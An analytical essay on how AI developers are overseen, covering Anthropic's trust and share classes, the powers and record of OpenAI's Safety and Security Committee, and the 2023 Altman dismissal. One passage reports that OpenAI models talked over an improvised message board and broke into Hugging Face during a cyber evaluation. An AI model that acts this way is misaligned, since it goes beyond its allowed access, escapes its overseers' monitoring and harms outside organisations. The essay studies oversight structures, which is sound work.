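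Under an agreement with the company, the trustees may also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, for example, or when the cost would be clearly unreasonable compared with the benefit. This is a broad right on paper, and better than most part-time overseers have. Its value depends on the trustees knowing what to ask for, so their lack of technical background matters here too.

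Apart from choosing directors, the trustees' role is advisory. Kahn says they advise leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. Anthropic has consulted them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities. It has also given them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, but management, which includes a Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the release decision.

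*The Filing*, an anonymous 2026 blog post on thesythesis.ai, says the trust can also request an external review of the company's risk reports. If so, this could be the most useful of its advisory powers, because an outside review would give trustees and directors evidence that management had not prepared. An anonymous post is weak support for such an important power, though, and the claim would need confirming in the policy itself.

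### The founders' share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. By the time it went public, the company had five classes of stock, which almost completely separate voting power from economic ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
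|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
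| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of four directors | No |

According to Popular AI, the founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. These seven are the only initial members of the Founder LLC, a limited liability company that holds the Class F share. "General matters" include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A merger would normally be a general matter too, so the founders could block a sale even if all four trust-elected directors wanted it.

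A founder who relies on shares with extra votes, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX, gradually loses control by selling them or giving them away. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, no matter how much new stock the company issues or how little the founders own. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

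This arrangement has a safety advantage because people who have given away most of their stock lose less money when a company delays a product. The drawback is that ordinary shareholders can't vote out founders who judge badly, and falling share prices will hurt the founders less than they hurt other shareholders.

Four of the seven founders can decide how the share votes, so four people can elect three directors. If no four founders agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders in effect decide the outcome. For example, if Class A votes divide 60–40 in favour of a proposal, Class A contributes 29.94 percentage points in favour and Class F another 30.06, and the proposal passes with 60%.

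Even then, the founders may have some influence. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion between them. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of some 17 billion shares, so the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Since at least a third of the stock is Class N, which has no vote, they hold about 15% or more of the Class A votes. Whether those votes count towards the split in a deadlock depends on the charter's definition.

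The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Until then, power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With seven members, four must agree on how to use 50.1% of the general vote, but with three members, only two must. If three of five members left, the arrangement would continue for 90 days with the remaining two.

After that, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with each group's three-year terms ending in a different year. Reuters compared this arrangement to the US Senate's and noted that companies once used it to resist hostile takeovers. A buyer of most of the Class A shares could not replace every shareholder-elected director in one year. The trust would still elect its four directors, and the Class T share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

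The prospectus also covers the loss of the Class T share. According to Reuters, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone not bound by the mission obtained that stock. This is a weaker protection than the trust because the new holder would choose the directors who interpret those provisions.

### The empty board seat and the tie-break

Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, who held the trust's other seat, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October.

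Narasimhan had joined only on 14 April, so these four people cannot have held the trust's four seats together for as long as seven weeks. When Kreps left, the trust's directors lost their four-to-three majority and made up three of the board's six members.

Under the charter of the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. This made Dario Amodei more likely than any other director to be decisive, as the count in the previous section showed. Because one seat was vacant, the board could split 3–3 even when everyone attended. Suppose the three trust-elected directors wanted to delay a model and the other three did not. The chief executive could decide the matter with his casting vote, whereas a fourth trust-elected director in the vacant seat could have given the three a majority.

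The outcome might differ in a vote on the chief executive's own job. He would have a conflict of interest and so could not break a tie, but a 3–3 vote would defeat the motion anyway. If he left the meeting, five directors would remain and three votes would be enough to pass it.

The vacancy left the trust without its majority and may also have left its directors unable to hold a meeting on their own. Under Delaware's default rules, four trust-elected directors could form a quorum without anyone else but three could not, so the other directors could have prevented a vote by staying away. Anthropic's bylaws may set a different rule.

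Trust-elected directors don't always vote together. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have spent their careers running large organisations, and on an ordinary commercial question they may agree with the Amodeis more often than with one another. The number of directors the trust elects matters in the rare case Anthropic designed the trust for, when safety and profit conflict and the board is divided over what to do.

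It is unclear whether the vacancy or the tie-break survived the listing. The company adopted a new charter when it went public, which may have removed the tie-break. Reuters named Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in its report of 27 October and mentioned no fourth trust-elected director. Under the final prospectus, the trust has a right to four of the seven seats, but they may not all be filled. Anthropic wrote in its October filing that the directors elected by the trust will make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which would be true even with a seat empty.

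If the trust has filled the seat, the tie-break hardly matters, because a tie could occur only if a director is absent or abstains. If the seat is still empty and the tie-break no longer exists, a 3–3 vote defeats any motion, and management continues doing whatever doesn't require the board's approval. The combination that loops described in October is the worst for the trust.

The listing probably also changed how the board's other seats are filled. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it also created a seat for investors so that their views would be directly represented. The general vote now elects all three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so outside investors appear to have lost the only seat they could fill themselves.

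### Can anyone override the trust?

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Its lawyers set out this method of amending the arrangement and two others. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or they could agree on one with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.

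Critics argued in 2024 that this last route might make the trust powerless. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be or who held the votes. If a few large investors and the founders could reach the threshold together, they could abolish the trust whenever they objected to how the trustees used their power. The trustees would then have good reason not to elect directors whom those stockholders would find troublesome.

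The charter of that period, on file in Delaware, contains part of the answer. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that relies on a language model to check its entries, gives the threshold for changing the trust as 75% of the voting power until November 2025. This was one of two alternatives, and the other depended on majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock. The site gives the figure as 85% from November 2025, again as one option among others. The often-repeated 85% is therefore an incomplete account of what it took to change the trust, even under the old charter.

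That charter also required the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, this means six directors, so at least three of the four directors the trust elects would have to agree to weaken it. This is strong protection if the rule still applies and no other document allows a way around it.

In October 2026, loops read the latest charter and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. loops therefore inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. This inference fits the lawyers' account that the same amendment procedures applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the company's main contracts with the trust.

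The listing then changed who holds the votes. By Zinner's figures, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares, which cannot vote on general matters. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the votes. If the 85% threshold still existed and counted the Class F share, no group could reach it without the founders, and the founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. Nobody has shown that the threshold works this way after the listing, but outside investors now seem very unlikely to try to override the trust against the founders' wishes.

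This weakens a criticism made before the founders' share became public. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (June 2026), Gioino reported an argument from Harvard Law School that investors would have the final say over Anthropic's mission. Gioino counted Anthropic as one of only three companies ever to give a mission's guardians the power to override investors in a for-profit business. The worry was reasonable then, because a listing seemed likely to spread votes among people who had bought the stock to make money. Anthropic instead sold shares that leave their owners with a permanent minority of the votes.

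The more serious challenge now comes from inside the company. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the employees would probably do so through their Class E stock. This stock has no economic value and carries votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A separate employee vote on changes to the trust would prevent the founders from making those changes alone.

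The strength of this check depends on how independent the employees are. They know the models better than any trustee does, and many joined because of the company's stated mission. They could refuse to help founders who wanted to abandon it. But they also work for those founders, and much of their wealth may be in Anthropic's stock. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the employees revolted in his support, as Stokel-Walker recalls. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, an employee vote might remove the trust's power just as the trustees tried to use it.

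Anthropic and its lawyers gave two main reasons for the override. The company called the trust an experiment, said it was not ready to recommend the design to others, and argued that people seldom get such designs right the first time. The lawyers added that the override protects stockholders from the trustees, five people who choose their own successors and have no money at stake. The trustees could make serious mistakes, and without an override nobody could correct them except through the courts. Both the company and its lawyers said the required supermajority would rise over time, as experience accumulated and the stakes grew.

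These are good reasons for having some kind of override, but they don't explain why its terms should be secret. The two most important unpublished documents are the trust agreement and a voting agreement. The trust agreement governs the trustees and presumably contains the procedure for dissolving the trust. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, and loops points out that this agreement could bind the trustees to elect directors in certain ways, so some of the trust's choices might not be free. When loops called on Anthropic to publish both agreements in October, it seemed possible that the company would do so as part of the listing.

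The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders with large enough long-term holdings, enforce the trust's terms. This probably means that they can go to court if trustees break the rules, since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could do so. Some readers worried in 2024 that it was a hidden way for investors to control the trustees, but this worry seems less important than the others.

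It is too strong to call the trust powerless, because it can elect and remove directors today without asking stockholders, and outside investors are unlikely to be able to take that power away. The trust is much weaker against the founders, who choose the other directors, run the company, hear about new trustees in advance and can apparently overrule the trust if the employees agree.

### How the trust has used its power

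The clearest evidence of the trust's influence is the list of directors it has elected. Two of them, Liddell and Narasimhan, made up the board's safety and risk committee in late October, so either could block a committee decision. A third, Hastings, was the lead independent director. Directors elected by the trust therefore had the formal lead on the questions that concern it most.

The appointments alone are weak evidence that the trust changes what Anthropic does, because all three appointees are experienced executives whom an ordinary nominating committee might well have chosen. Stronger evidence would be the trustees appointing a director whom management opposed, or removing one after a disagreement over safety. Advice that led the company to delay or restrict a model would also be evidence, but the trustees give their advice in private, and both they and the company have reasons to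 describe it favourably afterwards.

The trust has been slow to fill seats. In 2024 critics complained that it had not replaced two trustees who had left or filled an empty seat on the board. In 2026 it left Kreps's seat vacant for more than four months while Anthropic prepared the largest change in its ownership since its founding. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since good candidates without conflicts of interest are hard to find. If this was the seat that needs an additional approval, the trustees may not have caused the delay. But electing directors is the trust's only binding power, and a quarter of that power went unused during those months.

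## The power to halt a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a few directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can stop the company from releasing a model. They cannot by themselves remove the managers or directors who wanted to release it. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can replace directors but cannot hold back a model. The SSC's members have formally asked for a delay at least twice. In September 2026 they allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI had rated at the top of its own danger scale for cyberattacks.

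### From giving advice to halting releases

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, the first within 90 days. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was therefore helping to review his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. OpenAI then added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, while Altman was still a member.

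Altman and Taylor left the committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent committee of four: Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and report to it on models already in use, and the committee would approve a framework of launch criteria. It could also delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns, but it held this authority "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the four members could delay a release if the rest of the board objected.

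The legal basis is a unanimous written consent of the board, dated the day before the announcement. Such a consent requires every director's agreement, so Altman must have agreed too. The text was still unpublished two years later.

The committee could have lost its power soon afterwards, because in December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating the nonprofit from the business. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more influence than any other minority shareholder and would have spent its money on causes such as health care and education. A committee of the nonprofit's board would then have had no authority over releases. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan at the prompting of the attorneys general of Delaware and California.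 When the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit kept both its control of the company and the committee.

### How a release reaches the committee

The procedure comes from OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, but Stokel-Walker described the same sequence of decisions in November.

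The framework has two danger levels. A model with a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with a Critical capability could open entirely new routes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. A major release then goes through four steps:

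1. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It may recommend release, further testing or stronger protections.
2. Altman, or someone acting in his place, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
3. Company leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations.
4. The SSC may ask for more information, require further safeguards or halt the release.

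If Altman decides to release a model that the advisory group wanted to hold back, the SSC is the last check short of a vote by a full board. If he decides against a release, the committee has nothing to review, since it can stop a release but can't order one. The procedure therefore has several points at which a dangerous model can be stopped, but no way to appeal a mistaken decision by management to hold back a safe one.

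### Must the committee say yes?

It is unclear from the published terms whether the committee works under an approval rule or an objection rule. In the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which, read literally, is an approval rule. But the memorandum also gives the committee authority to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", which reads like an objection rule.

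Descriptions of how the committee works are just as mixed. Kolter has testified that members sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review", which implies that they complete a review before a model is released. *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, says that the committee has the final say over new models, but the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to company leaders and gives the committee "oversight" of it. Kolter described an ability to "request delays" when he spoke to the Associated Press for O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (2025).

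The committee most likely operates under an objection rule that works much like an approval rule for major models. It reviews these models before launch, and managers would take a serious risk by releasing one before the review ended, but no published rule requires them to wait for approval. The published descriptions also don't mention routine briefings on minor releases or on models used only by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI can probably proceed with those unless the committee objects. The contract would settle the question, and OpenAI had to give it to the California Attorney General, but the public has not seen it.

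The difference between an approval rule and an objection rule would matter most in a tie. The committee had four members until September 2026, so it could split 2–2 with everyone present. A 2–2 vote would block a release under an approval rule, but Altman's decision to release the model would stand under an objection rule.

### What California and Delaware obtained

Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Delaware and California both reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and, by Not For Private Gain's count, obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. California's terms are in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced largely the same terms the next day.

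One term lets the SSC halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Without these words, managers could argue that they were entitled to release a model that fell below the thresholds. The clause also covers harms that the thresholds don't measure well. The Critical thresholds concern biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, but Kolter told O'Brien that the committee also considers how chatbots affect people's mental health.

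The company's charter requires directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and expressly applies this rule to the SSC's decisions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could vote against a delay because it would cost investors a billion dollars, but an OpenAI director may not consider that loss when deciding a safety or security question.

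A director could still present a commercial reason as a reason about the mission, by arguing that revenue pays for safety research or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful competitor. Some of these arguments will be sincere and correct. A court would struggle to tell them from excuses, so the rule affects how directors argue more than how they vote.

The Foundation's own wealth makes this harder. Besides its stake in the company, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed. As worded, the mission rule should exclude the Foundation's gains too, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But those gains would also mean more money for charity, which a charity's directors may find hard to ignore.

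The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights attached to its Class N stock. While the Foundation holds this stock, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or issue other shares that vote on directors.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found that other shareholders can also dismiss them by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% against a dismissal and every share carried one vote, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would still choose the replacement. Investors could use this power to warn a director they considered too cautious, but they could hardly use it to take over the board.

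If managers released a model that the SSC had ordered them to hold back, the Foundation could sue under the contract, but a court case would come too late to keep the model private. A stronger response would be to replace the company's directors with new ones, who could then dismiss the managers. This option gives the SSC more backing than an outside adviser with only a contract would have. However, only the Foundation's full board can remove company directors, and most of its members are company directors themselves, so they would be voting on their own dismissal.

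The states mainly receive information and enforce the agreement. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year.

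None of this requires OpenAI to tell the states about a dangerous model before releasing it. The memorandum protects the committee's power from being quietly removed but lets the members decide whether to use it. A state could still act after a release if it believed the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties.

Neither side can end the agreement alone, but the control it describes lasts only "so long as" the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. This could matter if OpenAI goes public, which its finance chief told employees would happen in 2027 or sooner. In its September 2026 review of the restructuring, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's control and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

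### Who sits on the committee and on both boards

California and Delaware also tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. The SSC's chair must serve on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company's board, but for most of that year none was. OpenAI added two directors in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but appointed each of them to both boards.

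The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in any model evaluations or anything related to OpenAI.

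The Foundation's announcement names only Kolter and Christiano as members of the SSC. O'Brien found that the committee had four members in November 2025, still including Nakasone. If D'Angelo and Seligman have also stayed, it now has five. The table combines the September 2024 membership with the list of directors in Not For Private Gain's 2026 review, which also recorded the directors' business ties. Christiano has been added to the table.

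| Foundation director | Also a director of the company? | SSC member? | Business ties recorded in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | No | Chair | None |
| Paul Christiano | No, non-voting observer | Yes | Joined after the review |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Named in 2024 | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | Named in 2024 and 2025 | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Named in 2024 | None |
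| Sam Altman | Yes | Left in 2024 | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Yes, chair | Left in 2024 | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | Not named | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Not named | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Not named | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
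| Robin Vince | Yes | Not named | Leads the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Nine of the eleven Foundation directors therefore also sit on the company's board. They must attend annual training on how their two sets of duties differ, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give that training.

On a committee of five, Kolter and Christiano would be the only members without a seat on the company's board. If everyone attends, those two need one of the other three to halt a release. If one of the three abstains and the other two favour release, the release fails under an approval rule, because only two of the five members present have voted for it, but goes ahead under an objection rule, because only two have voted to stop it.

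The California memorandum restricts only who may chair the committee. The Foundation's board could give the other seats to any of its directors, including Altman, unless the unpublished consent of 2024 prevents it. Most members of that board also run or oversee the company. Its appointment of Christiano strengthened the committee, but other appointments could weaken the committee without changing its formal authority.

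In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stresses that these numbers are his personal beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He says his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members take these issues. His vote counts for no more than theirs, but he can explain a technical danger to colleagues who might otherwise depend on management's account of it.

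### What the committee has done

The committee's first known review was of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The committee examined the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit for launch and the results of its safety evaluations. OpenAI did not report any changes that the members required.

For more than a year after that, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever delayed anything. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He disclosed it in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the case that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought over the company's move away from nonprofit status. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and that its requests for information had held up a release on many other occasions. He also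 said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, but he didn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept. A refusal that stopped an important launch would be a better test, but there is no public record of one.

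The committee's role in the summer's security failure is less clear. OpenAI's models had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May 2026, and some of them broke into Hugging Face in July. Staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain, which assembled this chronology, could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the problems before the break-in. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

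The committee had the authority to intervene earlier, because the California memorandum has it oversee safety processes for "model development and deployment". But the published procedure gives it a regular briefing only when a major release approaches. That procedure would not have alerted it to a dangerous test in June unless staff or managers chose to report it. The committee's part-time directors can require safeguards during development, but that right is of little use if they learn about a problem from the news.

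#### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

The incident came just before the committee's most important known decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Later that month, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and suspended many Astra workloads that did not meet a stricter security standard. It restarted the run on 28 August.

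OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating before. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, followed on 3 September, and the company released Astra that week.

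The SSC had the final say on Astra, according to 凤凰网, so its members either approved the release or decided not to stop it. No account of their vote, their reasons or any conditions they set has become public. They could have been following the tests since early August, so the two days between the public rating and the system card do not necessarily mean that they hurried. A model rated Critical can still be released if its safeguards are good enough.

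The Preparedness Framework, the standard the committee had to apply, did not specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that the company still had not done so just before the launch. OpenAI's planned measures for Astra included isolated testing environments, tighter network access, extra monitoring and stronger protection of the model's weights, but the review objected that OpenAI was improvising them. Unless a new version of the framework appeared in the last few days before the launch, the committee had no written standard for judging whether the most dangerous model OpenAI had built was safe enough.

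Without a standard, the committee's members could not check whether the company had followed its own rules, so they had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable. They may also be partly responsible for the standard's absence. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework for launches. If this meant the Preparedness Framework, the members could have insisted on an update before training produced a Critical model.

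Christiano took no part in the decision as a member because the Foundation did not announce his appointment until the following week. Kolter was therefore the only SSC member at the time who did not also sit on the company's board. If the other three members supported the release, his vote could not have stopped it.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision was a setback for a company in a close race, and it shows that OpenAI's process can end in a refusal.

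OpenAI's decision to delay the model is not evidence that the SSC refused to allow its release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole. The Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against release and Altman could have agreed, leaving the committee nothing to halt. The committee could also have required the delay, or managers could have held the model back because they expected the committee to require it. The decision came 19 days after Christiano's appointment, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

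### Does the committee lack the will to use its power?

Not For Private Gain has made the most detailed case that the nonprofit's oversight is weaker than it looks. It is not a neutral observer, since the people who signed its review work for two organisations that campaign on AI safety, and OpenAI had subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. But the review checks the agreements term by term and credits OpenAI where it finds evidence of compliance. It rates the company "compliant" on the power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony, and "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that directors consider only the mission, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

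That second rating is stronger than the evidence allows. The attack shows that employees made serious mistakes in containing and monitoring models. It doesn't show that directors weighed profits against safety, or that they had enough information to do so. A failure to pass information up to the board would explain the same events.

The charge that the committee lacks the will to act is also hard to prove from the small number of formal delays. A committee may formally delay few releases because managers don't propose what they know it will refuse, or because it rarely looks closely. Kolter's statement that requests for information often delayed releases favours the first explanation, since members who ask for more data are presumably reading what they already have. The significance of two formal delays in about twenty months also depends on how many models the committee reviewed, a number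 OpenAI has not published.

The complaint that too little is on the public record is much stronger. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar who worries that directors will be dazzled by profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. She still thinks the final agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

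Kolter's defence is that the committee's proceedings are confidential. There are good reasons for confidentiality, since members speak more freely in private and a detailed account of why a model failed could reveal its weaknesses to attackers. But these reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. In court, Kolter disclosed the number of formal delays without revealing anything an attacker could use. The committee could publish each year how many models it has reviewed, how many it has delayed and whether management has ever disagreed. Christiano argues that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can currently verify very little about the committee he has joined.

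The agreements require OpenAI to report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission, and it could include such figures there. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to explain what the SSC had known about the Hugging Face incident and when the committee had halted or delayed models. The agreements don't require that much detail.

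OpenAI does not appear to have answered the review point by point. 凤凰网 reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about his position. The company's other statements answer parts of the criticism. For example, the review argues that the Frontier Governance Framework, a newer document OpenAI wrote to comply with California and EU law, weakens the company's commitments. The review found that it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging safeguards. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) maintained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Both claims can be true, because the older policy still describes how OpenAI decides on releases, but breaking it may not carry the same legal penalties.

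A shortage of staff may limit the committee more than a lack of will. In November 2025 Calvin told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced work on grants and general operations. In the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a fair description of who runs the tests, but it leaves out the SSC's role in checking the company's work.

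The California memorandum obliges the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, model access and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the decision of the Foundation's board "shall control". The Foundation could therefore ask for company engineers to examine the next model on the committee's behalf, although they would be less independent than staff it hired itself. It could also afford to hire its own staff, since its stake is worth close to $200 billion.

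## The power to dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

If OpenAI's managers ignored an order from the SSC, someone would have to dismiss them. The nonprofit's board has tried to dismiss a chief executive once, on Friday 17 November 2023, when four directors removed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their seats. No court had overturned their decision, and neither staff nor investors had a vote on it. The episode is the best-documented example of the gap between a board's formal power (what its rules allow) and its usable power (what it can do and make last).

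### Six directors and four votes

Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman, and their four votes were a majority of the board. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called the board unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

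The four also had to act without warning the other two. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes bylaws from January 2016 that made this possible. A board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting required every director's consent. But the directors were also the nonprofit's "members", and a majority of members could remove a director by signing a written consent, without notice or a meeting. The four could therefore remove Altman and Brockman as directors first. They would then be the whole board and could unanimously dismiss Altman as chief executive.

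It is an inference that they took this route. OpenAI must have amended the bylaws at some point, because the 2016 version allowed at most seven directors and the board had nine in early 2023.

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during 2023, and OpenAI did not replace them. On a board of nine, the four would have been one vote short of a majority. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the record of his sworn testimony in October 2025 for *Musk v. Altman*. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

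At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

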